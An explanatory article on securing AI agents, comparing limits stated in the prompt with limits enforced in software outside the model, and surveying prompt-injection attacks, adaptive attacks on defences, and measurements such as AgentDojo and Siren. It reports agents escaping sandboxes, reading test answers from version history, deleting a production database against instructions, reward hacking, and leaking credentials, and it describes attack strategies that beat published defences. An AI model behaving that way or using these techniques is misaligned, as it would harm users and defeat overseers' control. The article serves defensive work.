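# Enforcing Limits on AI Agents from Outside the Model, Compared with Instructing the Model to Behave

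## How an AI agent acts, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model in a loop with software that turns some of the model's outputs into actions. A chatbot only returns text, but an agent can also search a mailbox, edit a file or pay a bill. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as hybrid systems, in which a model chooses at run time the sequence of steps that a programmer would once have fixed in advance.

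Developers limit what an agent does in two ways. Prompt-based restraint means stating the limits to the model in text, for instance "never email anyone outside the company", and it works only as far as the model follows them. Training a model to refuse certain requests also depends on what the model outputs. Outside enforcement applies the limits in software that the model's output cannot change, so a forbidden action fails even if the model requests it. The choice has become more pressing as agents have gained wider access. According to *How we contain Claude across products*, a 2026 engineering post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, the company's staff now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected outright a year earlier.

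### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the risks with an ordinary office request. A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails on the progress of Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. The agent would handle the request roughly as follows.

1. The application, meaning the developer's software around the model, opens a conversation with a system message. This holds standing instructions and a description of each tool, that is, each function the model may request. Two tools suffice here: `read_emails` and `send_email`.
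2. The application adds the user's request and sends the whole conversation to the model.
3. The model returns a tool call: a request, in a fixed format, to run `read_emails` with the search term "Project X". Nothing has yet happened in the mailbox.
4. The application parses the request, runs the function and appends the emails to the conversation.
5. The application sends the lengthened conversation back to the model. The model composes a summary and returns a second tool call, `send_email`, with the manager's address and the summary as arguments.
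6. The application sends the email, appends a confirmation and queries the model again. The model replies in plain text that the summary has gone out, and the loop ends.

Throughout, the model only requests actions, and the application executes them. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* likewise leaves execution to the developer's code, and Costa and colleagues point out that the application can choose whether to execute a requested call.

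The one exception is that Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and usually notifies the developer's application of a call only after it has finished. A developer can switch these tools on or off, but Anthropic would have to run any check on individual calls.

Tool calls also differ in what they put at risk. Kim and colleagues separate retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something. For security, a more useful category is consequential actions, which are tool calls that change something or send data out, such as a payment, a deletion or an email. Even a call that seems only to read can be consequential, since a web search sends the search terms to someone else's server.

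Prompt-based restraint is text in the conversation, usually in the system message, and can influence only what the model outputs. Outside enforcement acts later in the agent's loop, between the tool call and its execution, where a reference monitor (a component that checks every action against the policy before it takes effect) can block the call.

### Prompt injection

Suppose now that one of the Project X emails comes from an attacker and contains an order to ignore all earlier instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. At step 4 the application appends this email to the conversation along with the honest ones, and at step 5 the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's order as one continuous text. Markers show who each message came from, but they do not stop the model from acting on an order inside an email. According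 to NIST, the US standards institute, current agents generally have to combine trusted instructions and task data in one input, and attackers exploit the lack of separation.

Prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. Researchers first studied the direct form, in which the person typing to the model enters text that overrides the system message. In the indirect form, the text is in content that the agent reads. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with introducing indirect injection in 2023, and explains that the attacker never interacts with the model and only needs to be able to write somewhere the agent will look, such as a hotel review or an inbox. The attacker may want the agent to call a tool that the user's task doesn't require, or to call a legitimate tool with different arguments. The Project X email uses the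 second approach, which is easier because the user has already asked the agent to send an email and the attacker only needs to change the recipient and body.

A user can deliver a direct injection without knowing it. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested this by phishing a colleague with an email that looked like ordinary collaboration and contained a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read stored cloud credentials and post them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the user had entered the instruction, a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the agent's environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing request or the agent's access to the credential files.

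### Three sources of harm

Injection is one way among several for an agent to do damage. Anthropic sorts the risks by where they start.

A user can direct the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. A careless user might ask the agent to bypass a check they find annoying, or to run a destructive command they do not understand.

A model can also misbehave when nobody has asked it to. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code) to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic says that better models misread situations less often but are also better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Costa and colleagues note that a model can also misinterpret the user or make an unnecessary tool call even when all the data it has read is trustworthy.

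The last source is an outside attacker, who may use prompt injection or a conventional attack on the software around the model. Kim and colleagues also consider attackers with access to the agent's internals, who might plant a backdoor in the model or false entries in the agent's memory. An agent corrupted this way would look from the outside much like a model that misbehaves on its own.

In the Project X task, all three sources can lead to a `send_email` call with a recipient who should not get the message. The user might give a competitor's address, the model might pick the wrong person from the address book, or the planted email might supply the attacker's address. A check made when the application receives the call does not need to establish why the model produced it, which is a large part of the appeal of outside enforcement.

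Deciding which recipients are wrong requires a standard, and the sources differ on this too. Work on prompt injection usually treats the user's instructions as the standard. Costa and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both assume that user messages are trusted. A defence built on that assumption can stop the planted email but still let the agent carry out a malicious user's request exactly.

### Where each restraint meets the planted email

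A developer who relies on prompt-based restraint might add a sentence to the system message telling the model to treat the content of emails as information and never follow instructions in them. Any effect this instruction has occurs at step 5, when the model processes the emails and produces its next output. If the model obeys it, the model never requests the email the attacker wants sent, and the application has nothing to refuse. If the model follows the attacker instead, it returns a well-formed `send_email` call. The developer's instruction has no further effect at that point, and an application without a check of its own will execute the call.

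An outside check then receives the name of the function, the attacker's address and the text of the mailbox's top email. If the policy lets this task send mail only to the manager, the check compares the attacker's address with the manager's and refuses the call. The comparison doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted email was. Costa and colleagues' system would refuse the same call by a different method. It labels data by origin and blocks consequential actions once untrusted text could have influenced them.

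The policy must be specific enough to allow the legitimate call and block the malicious one. Removing the agent's access to `send_email` would stop the attack but also keep the agent from doing its task. A rule restricting recipients would not help if an attacker planted an email with instructions to describe a failing project as on schedule, because the false summary would still go to the right person.

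### AgentDojo and its two measures

To compare defences, researchers need many such situations and an agreed way of scoring them. Much of the work on agents uses *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built for this purpose. It simulates four workplaces, each with its own tools and data. The agent receives a user task, such as paying a bill, and text it will read during the task contains an injected goal, such as sending money to the attacker. The benchmark pairs every user task in a workplace with every injected goal there.

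| Workplace | User tasks | Injected goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (bookings) | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has since grown. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses 949 pairs. *agentdojo inspect*, a US government adaptation, added Workspace goals about mass data theft, which the main version now includes. Eight extra goals across 40 Workspace tasks would account for the increase exactly. Scores from the original and expanded versions are therefore not strictly comparable.

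AgentDojo reports two measures for each agent. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Task completion, which the benchmark calls utility, is the share of cases in which the agent does what the user wanted, measured both with and without an attack. Short programs determine both by checking the state of the simulated workplace afterwards, for example whether money was transferred or an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

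The original results are now out of date. In 2024, every model completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and injections against OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack pairs. One defence from that evaluation is still relevant to the Project X case. Before reading anything untrusted, the model chose the tools that the task required and lost access to the rest. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this cut attack success on GPT-4o to 7.5%. But in 17% of the pairs, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack, for example when the task is to send an email.

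Attack success rate and task completion need to be read together, since an agent that refuses everything has a perfect attack score. Even together, they can miss a defence's benefits. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that on 20 Banking pairs, two 2026 models had an attack success rate of zero with no defence. An outside gateway still blocked seven calls that the models had requested on the attacker's behalf, including payments and two password changes. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and task completion without an attack fell from 100% to 80%. The scores reflected this drop but not the seven blocked calls, because the attack success rate was already zero.

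A model can request harmful calls and still score zero because the benchmark counts only attacks that take effect. *Bounded Agents* simulated a model wholly under the attacker's control by issuing the attacker's tool calls directly. Even without any defence, some of these attacks failed to register, for example because the data to be stolen had not yet reached the agent. Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, recorded requests and effects separately. A warning in the system message and an outside confirmation gate each reduced attack success to zero. With the warning, the model still requested a high-risk action in 22% of attack cases, mostly without usable arguments. With the gate, it requested one in 50% of cases, and the gate stopped every one. The agent with the warning completed none of 20 harmless tasks, while the agent with the gate completed all 20. Yin wrote the defences and most of the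 attack texts, so the size of these differences is weak evidence, but the distinction between requesting a call and carrying it out is sound.

How often an attack succeeds also depends on where the attacker's text appears. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran 13 models on AgentDojo with identical attack text placed either in a tool's output, which is the usual test, or in the tool's description, which the model sees beforehand. When the text moved from the output to the description, the attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 74.6% for Google's Gemini-3-Flash but fell from 54.9% to 6.8% for GPT-4.1.

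Most published figures come from fixed attack texts, but a real attacker can try again. Ma and colleagues had a second language model rewrite the injections repeatedly, using only information about which attempts had worked. PIGuard, a classifier that screens incoming text for injections, had stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the rewritten ones succeeded. The weakness lies in the method of testing, although the model is an old one. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that agent, but the rewritten attacks got through all of them except Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

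## What an instruction to the model can and cannot guarantee

A developer can write limits into the prompt for an agent's model, train the model to respect them, or screen the model's input and output text. Each of these methods only changes how likely the model is to request a forbidden action.

Prompting is the easiest way to restrain a model. A developer can add a sentence to the system message in a minute, and the sentence can express limits that would be hard to write as code, such as "don't share anything the client would find embarrassing". More elaborate versions include Spotlighting, which uses delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text and adds an instruction about which parts to follow. Another is Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the real task comes last in the model's input.

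In instruction-hierarchy training, the developer ranks instructions by source, typically with the system message first, the user's messages second and tool outputs last. The developer then trains the model on conversations in which these conflict, and rewards outputs that follow the higher-ranked text. A model trained this way should be less likely to obey the planted Project X email, because the email arrives in a tool's output. The ranking gives no protection when the attacker's text arrives as the user's own message, as it did in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

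A classifier is a separate model that scores text as safe or suspicious. It resembles outside enforcement in one respect: if it flags an email, ordinary software can withhold the email from the agent, and the agent's model cannot overrule that decision. But the decision to flag is itself a learned judgement about text that the attacker wrote, so an attacker can look for wording that the classifier scores as safe. For this reason, Anthropic groups classifiers with system prompts and training, and says they shape only what an agent "tends to do".

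### Why a tendency is not a bound

A bound here is a guarantee such as "no email read during this task can cause a payment to a new payee", which holds whatever the email contains. The argument that prompts, training and classifiers cannot provide a bound has three premises: instructions and data reach the model as one stream of tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), the model's tendency to obey instructions is learned, and an attacker can retry and adapt.

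Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) conclude from this, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, that defences inside the model offer no guarantee, but they do not claim that these defences always fail. Some keep the success rates of fixed attacks low, and Narisetty and colleagues think them useful as one layer among several.

The premise about the token stream is easiest to understand by comparison with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, and its program builds each database command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. A visitor can type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and then some SQL code, which the database runs as a command. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database parses the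 command before it inserts the name as a value, so nothing the visitor types can become a command. This protection does not depend on recognising malicious names, so it also covers names that no one has thought of yet.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against the comparison in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He had noticed that security professionals with a web application background often assumed the two problems were alike, and so expected a similar fix. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no parsing stage that separates commands from values. Narisetty and colleagues add that a database can separate them because SQL has a formal grammar, while natural language has no grammar that would let a model do the same.

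Markers around each message identify where the text came from, and an application can prevent outsiders from forging them, but no mechanism forces the model to use that information. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that current models do not separate instructions from data well enough for practical use, and that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably makes them do so.

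These measurements are better evidence than the observation that models only predict tokens. A token predictor can learn to treat quoted text differently from commands, and the low attack rates of recent models suggest that some have largely learned it. The shared token stream is a feature of present designs. It explains why there is no guarantee that a model will keep the two separate, but not how often it fails to. David C is also cautious in places, writing that prompt injection may well never be mitigated as completely as SQL injection was.

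David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has privileges and is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is inherently confusable, so developers should design for the case in which the attacker succeeds. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

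### Attacks that adapt to the defence

The other two premises can be tested experimentally. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model.

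All the attacks repeated the same steps of proposing a text, scoring how well it worked, and keeping and revising the best candidates. In the search attack, a language model rewrote earlier attempts using feedback from the defended system. In the reinforcement-learning attack, training changed the attacking model's weights based on which attempts worked. Nasr and colleagues also used a gradient method, which calculates from the target model's internals which tokens to replace, and ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

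| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised anti-jailbreak text to the prompt | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist injections | Every case tested |
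| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections in agents | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

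Success rates differed greatly between fixed and adaptive attacks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences for injection. The reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%.

The successful attacks show why the defences failed. One attack on Prompt Sandwiching claimed that inviting an outsider to the company's Slack was a validation step needed before the user's request. Repeating the user's request does not help here, because the invitation is presented as part of fulfilling it. An attack on a classifier described deleting a file as a company policy for rescheduling meetings. A classifier strict enough to catch that sentence would also flag a lot of ordinary office text. Against the models trained to resist injection, the reinforcement-learning attacker mostly imitated system messages, so it exploited the ranking that the training was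 supposed to teach.

An older result supports the same conclusion, even though the attacks were not adapted to the defense. Narisetty and colleagues report that existing attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which has an instruction hierarchy, scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 means complete success.

Nasr and colleagues tested the defences under conditions that favoured the attacker. Their search attack could see a classifier's confidence score. Someone emailing a stranger's agent would not receive that score, but could rehearse on a copy of the same product. As is standard in security research, they assumed an attacker with ample computing power and knowledge of the system, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They also warn against comparing the defences by their scores, since the benchmarks differed. PIGuard's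 results show how much the conditions matter. It let through 71% of attacks in their tests, but 28% in those by Ma and colleagues, whose attacker had less feedback.

The contest contained 40 challenges based on AgentDojo, and participants beat every one. On a subset where the search attack and the human contestants can be compared, the attack succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants collectively succeeded every time. A challenge counted as beaten if any contestant beat it, so the human success rate measures what hundreds of people can do with repeated tries.

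The models in these experiments are now old, and the percentages do not describe current models. A test can show that a defence is broken, but if the attacks fail, it shows only that those attacks failed. That limit still applies to the much lower rates that developers have published since.

### The arithmetic of retries

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.1% per attempt, an attacker has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and needs about 693 attempts for an even chance.

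Anthropic has published rates for several numbers of attempts, so readers can compare the formula with measurements. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat's coverage of that model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The figures for Opus 4.7 come directly from Anthropic.

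| Claude model | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 took the same test, so their rows can be compared. The other figures come from different tests, so they show how risk grows for each model but not how much one model improved on another. Sources also describe the Opus 4.5 test differently. The Decoder attributes the figures to a general benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, while Narisetty and colleagues attribute them to attacks on coding agents.

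Every measured rate is below what the formula predicts. Rounding alone could explain this for Opus 4.7, since a true rate of 0.056% would appear as 0.1% and would give about 5.5% after 100 independent attempts. Rounding cannot explain the gap for Opus 4.5. The likely reason is that some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. If every attack succeeds in five of 100 scenarios and no attack succeeds in the other 95, the success rate is 5% after one attempt and still 5% after 100. An attacker who learns from failures should do better on later attempts, which would raise the rates above the formula's prediction, but in these tests the differences between scenarios evidently mattered more.

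The levelling-off protects a user only if that user's situation is one of the resistant ones, and the user cannot tell this from the average. It also does not help against an attacker with many targets. If 10,000 agents each read the same malicious email and the average chance of success is 0.1%, the attacker can expect ten successes, whether or not the attempts are independent. Real emails may be weaker or stronger than a benchmark's attacks, so this example illustrates scale and is not a forecast.

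The rate per attempt also depends on what the agent is doing. In a constrained coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts even without additional safeguards. On a graphical interface, where the agent works from what is on the screen, safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer and smaller model, resists injection better than any earlier Haiku model, but that most of its remaining weakness on one Gray Swan benchmark was in graphical computer use.

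### Whether better training will solve the problem

The falling attack success rates are the best argument against relying on Nasr and colleagues' results. On the same benchmark, the rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. If the trend continues, a developer might reasonably ask whether the missing guarantee matters in practice.

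The lack of a guarantee may not matter for many tasks. A small risk of a bad summary is tolerable when an agent summarises public news articles. The published rates are harder to rely on for an agent that can make payments.

Attack success rates depend on which attacks the test includes. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the benchmark for Opus 5 contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, and that Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. It replaced an earlier benchmark on which Claude models had come close to a perfect score. The figure for Opus 4.7 comes from that earlier benchmark, so the drop from 5–6% to 2.0% does not measure progress. Testers will presumably replace the new benchmark too once models do well enough on it.

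Finding no successful attack in the 129 browser scenarios also does not prove that none is possible. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, up to 2.3% of those situations could still be vulnerable, at the usual 95% confidence level. This figure does not account for attackers choosing their situations deliberately.

Progress has also been uneven between developers. Schneier on Security reports that, within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time, barely below the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The figure for Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, was 16.5%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describes a later comparison by Gray Swan with an even wider range of attack success rates: 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3%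 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A developer who moves an agent to a cheaper model can therefore greatly weaken its prompt-based restraint, even if the prompt stays the same.

Few developers publish enough for a customer to judge this in advance. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies in spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rates rise with repeated attempts. OpenAI published a single score for known attacks on its connectors (links to outside services), and Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

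A model that resists injection better may not handle malicious users better, so developers can't rely on injection scores alone. In tests of coding and computer use without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models Anthropic compared, though it also helped most often with legitimate security work.

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Anthropic says that protection in the model will never be completely effective. If attacks succeed less often, developers should expect fewer incidents, but the lower rate does not rule out any particular action by the agent.

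### Breaking written rules without an attacker

Agents also break rules when nobody is trying to make them. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his account, he had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent in writing not to make any without permission. The agent deleted his production database anyway. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, a change that does not depend on the agent obeying a freeze. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model had posted to public GitHub, the code-sharing site, against its instructions.

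*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four better documented but less clear-cut cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during security tests. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Because the instructions were wrong about the environment, the models did not plainly disobey a rule. But the incidents show another weakness of using instructions as a safeguard, which is that telling a model a limit exists does not put that limit in place. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious, so they seem to be rare.

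Individual cases cannot show how often agents break rules. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, November 2026) reports a test at Anthropic that gives a better measure. Siren gives an agent a routine task in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness, and places something useful outside. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the researchers built 26 sandboxes, each with a configuration mistake or an easily found flaw, so that the test would measure whether the model chose to leave, not whether it had the skill to. Some tasks could not be finished from inside. Some messages stressed urgency or urged the agent to look everywhere, but none gave it permission to leave.

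Six Claude models went through more than 1,700 scenarios. The four most recent looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of them. They misused what they found in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5, the two earlier models. In a typical misuse, the model read a login credential outside the sandbox and ran a command with it.

The researchers then added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the models' instructions. One rule forbade reading the host machine's files outside the workspace. Another required the agent to stop and report if its task needed access it did not have. Attempts to reach outside fell by 68% to 96%, depending on the model. For the recent models, the remaining rate was about 2% or less, but Mythos 5 still went outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios.

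These results are good evidence that instructing models to behave is worthwhile. Much of the original behaviour seems to have occurred because models did not know where the boundary was or what to do when they reached it. Giving the agent a tool for reporting the weakness also lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points, probably because the agent then had another option when it could not continue the task. But once the rules were in the prompt, the remaining cases were violations of explicit instructions, and the same instructions affected different models very differently.

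The percentages do not measure rates in everyday use. O'Rahilly and Kaviani designed the scenarios to be tempting and ran the models without the protections in Anthropic's released products, as Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes. Both choices would make the figures higher than everyday rates. But the recent models' reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. The researchers do not know whether the newer models were more careful because of their training or because they suspected a test. If suspicion explains part of the improvement, the newer models could behave worse outside tests.

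Gray Swan's comparison also covers a related problem, reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task it was given. Fakti.bg reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Reward hacking overlaps only partly with breaking a written rule, since a model can exploit a scoring flaw that no rule mentions. The differences between models are as wide as those for prompt injection.

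According to Exame, Anthropic tells developers in its documentation for managed agents that the model's behaviour is not a security control, and warns that an agent may look for another route after being blocked. It recommends restricting network access to the destinations the agent needs and reviewing those permissions regularly.

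## What it means to enforce a limit outside the model

Blocking forbidden actions in software is a much older idea than language models. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and asked a panel of experts how to protect classified files from a malicious user. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's proposal to place a reference monitor between programs and everything they might use. The panel assumed that the malicious user could run any program, so it did not try to make programs well behaved.

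Such a monitor checks each attempted access against a table whose rows are users or programs and whose columns are files, devices or other programs. Each cell lists the permitted operations, such as reading or writing. A monitor for an agent's tool calls can work the same way, treating the model as the untrusted program. Agent developers have mostly assumed instead that the model will cooperate. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds that agents treat the model as a cooperative component, whereas an operating system assumes that a running program may be hostile.

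### Anderson's three requirements

Anderson required three things of any real monitor.

- Always invoked: the monitor runs on every access. If some programs can skip it, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
- Tamperproof: the programs that the monitor controls cannot change it.
- Small enough to verify: people can analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, or that it always runs.

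Anderson showed that a commercial system of the time, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system, failed all three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write data on a device, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with that memory check switched off. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Testers had also broken into it several times, so it could not protect itself.

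Li and colleagues apply the same requirements to agents. Rules in a prompt meet none of them, because the model can ignore the rules, injected text can override them, and nobody can verify what effect they will have on a neural network. In their audit, Li and colleagues rate sandboxes and software that intercepts tool calls as capable of being always invoked and tamperproof. These ratings describe what a mechanism can achieve, but a particular product may fall short.

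### One tool call on its way through a monitor

Suppose the planted Project X email has worked, and the model has returned a `send_email` call with the attacker's address. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor, ARM, that could intercept this call. ARM is a proxy that runs as a separate process from the model and relays messages between the agent and the server that runs the tools.

1. The application sends the call to ARM, because it has no other connection to the mail tool.
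2. ARM puts the call through four layers of checks in a fixed order. The early layers apply unconditional limits. Later ones consider where the data came from and apply the operator's own rules.
3. Each layer either passes the call or denies it, and a single denial ends the evaluation. If the operator has written a rule that only the manager may receive mail, the call fails here and never reaches the mail server.
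4. The agent receives notice of the refusal. *Kairos* (2026), which describes another monitor, explains that an agent without this notice might continue as if the email had gone out.

ARM forwards the call only if all four layers pass it, but whether every call goes through ARM depends on the installation. If the agent also has a tool that can reach the mail server directly, ARM is no longer always invoked, however good its checks are.

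A monitor can also take account of what the agent has already done. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, work through the case of an agent that tests a client's websites for security flaws. The client permits two types of web request that only retrieve information, GET and HEAD, to subdomains of example.com, up to a total of 10,000. The monitor allows an action if its target is in scope, its type is on the permitted list and not on the forbidden list, any declared disclosure goes to an authorised recipient, and the budget has room. The budget condition for a new action *e*, after actions *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, is

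cost(*e*) + cost(*e*₁) + … + cost(*e*ₙ) ≤ *B*,

where *B* is the limit. Each request costs 1, so the monitor allows the 10,000th and refuses the next. When a page redirects the agent to admin.example-corp.com, which looks similar but belongs to a different domain, the monitor refuses the follow-up request. It refuses a request to an attacker's server for the same reason.

A monitor can delay its decision instead of allowing or denying an action immediately. *Kairos* points out that operators often cannot specify in advance everything a user will want, so a monitor that must decide immediately will either refuse legitimate work or let attacks through. It proposes letting the agent edit staged copies of files, then checking the changes before making them final. A monitor can also hold an email, but nobody can undo it once it is sent.

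### Where the check can sit

A check at the tool call can examine the requested call, but a single permitted call may take many actions. For example, one call to a tool that runs shell commands, which are text commands to the operating system, can read files, open network connections and start other programs. Developers therefore also put checks at lower levels of the system.

| Place | What it controls | What it can miss |
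|---|---|---|
| Tool-call gate | The function and its arguments | What a permitted command does once it is running |
| Operating-system sandbox | Files and network connections of the programs inside it | Tools and helper programs that run outside it |
| Virtual machine | Everything that crosses between a simulated computer and the real one | Damage inside the machine and its shared folders |
| Network proxy | Where outgoing traffic may go | Misuse of a permitted destination |
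| Credentials kept out of reach | Which passwords and keys the agent can obtain at all | Misuse of any access the agent does receive |

Li and colleagues tested how much it matters where a limit is enforced in three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. All three ran the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, in containers without internet access. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the agent's workspace even in the mode that turns off permission checks, but a shell command in that mode could write to the same place. In all five runs with the real model, the model wrote the file through the shell without any attacker involved, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had refused.

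An operating-system sandbox closes this gap by restricting the running program, whichever tool started it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the sandbox in Claude Code covers shell commands and any programs they start. It does not cover the built-in file and web tools, which follow separate permission rules. It also does not cover local tool servers and certain helper commands, which run with the user's full access. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, notes that users have to turn this sandbox on.

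Checks lower in the system have less information about what an action means. As David and colleagues explain, a check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can control which address a program contacts. But if the traffic is encrypted, the check cannot distinguish retrieving a page from submitting a form. A policy that depends on the type of request therefore needs a check where the request is still readable.

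Keeping credentials out of an agent's reach works differently because it requires no decision when the agent acts. The agent cannot leak a password it never receives, no matter why it tries.

### When the judge is another model

Some products have a second model act as a judge, which reads each proposed action and approves or rejects it. As with the classifiers that screen incoming text, a model makes the decision and ordinary software enforces it. The judge, however, bases its decision partly on text that the agent wrote. Li and colleagues describe such a judge as outside the agent "but not outside the data". In Codex CLI, the judge also receives tool outputs and the agent's justification for the action, and the software stores the judge's verdict in a file that the agent can write to.

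NVIDIA's red team, staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses, tried to trick judge models into approving something harmful, which Li and colleagues did not try. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, reports that three techniques reliably defeated both prompt rules and judge models.

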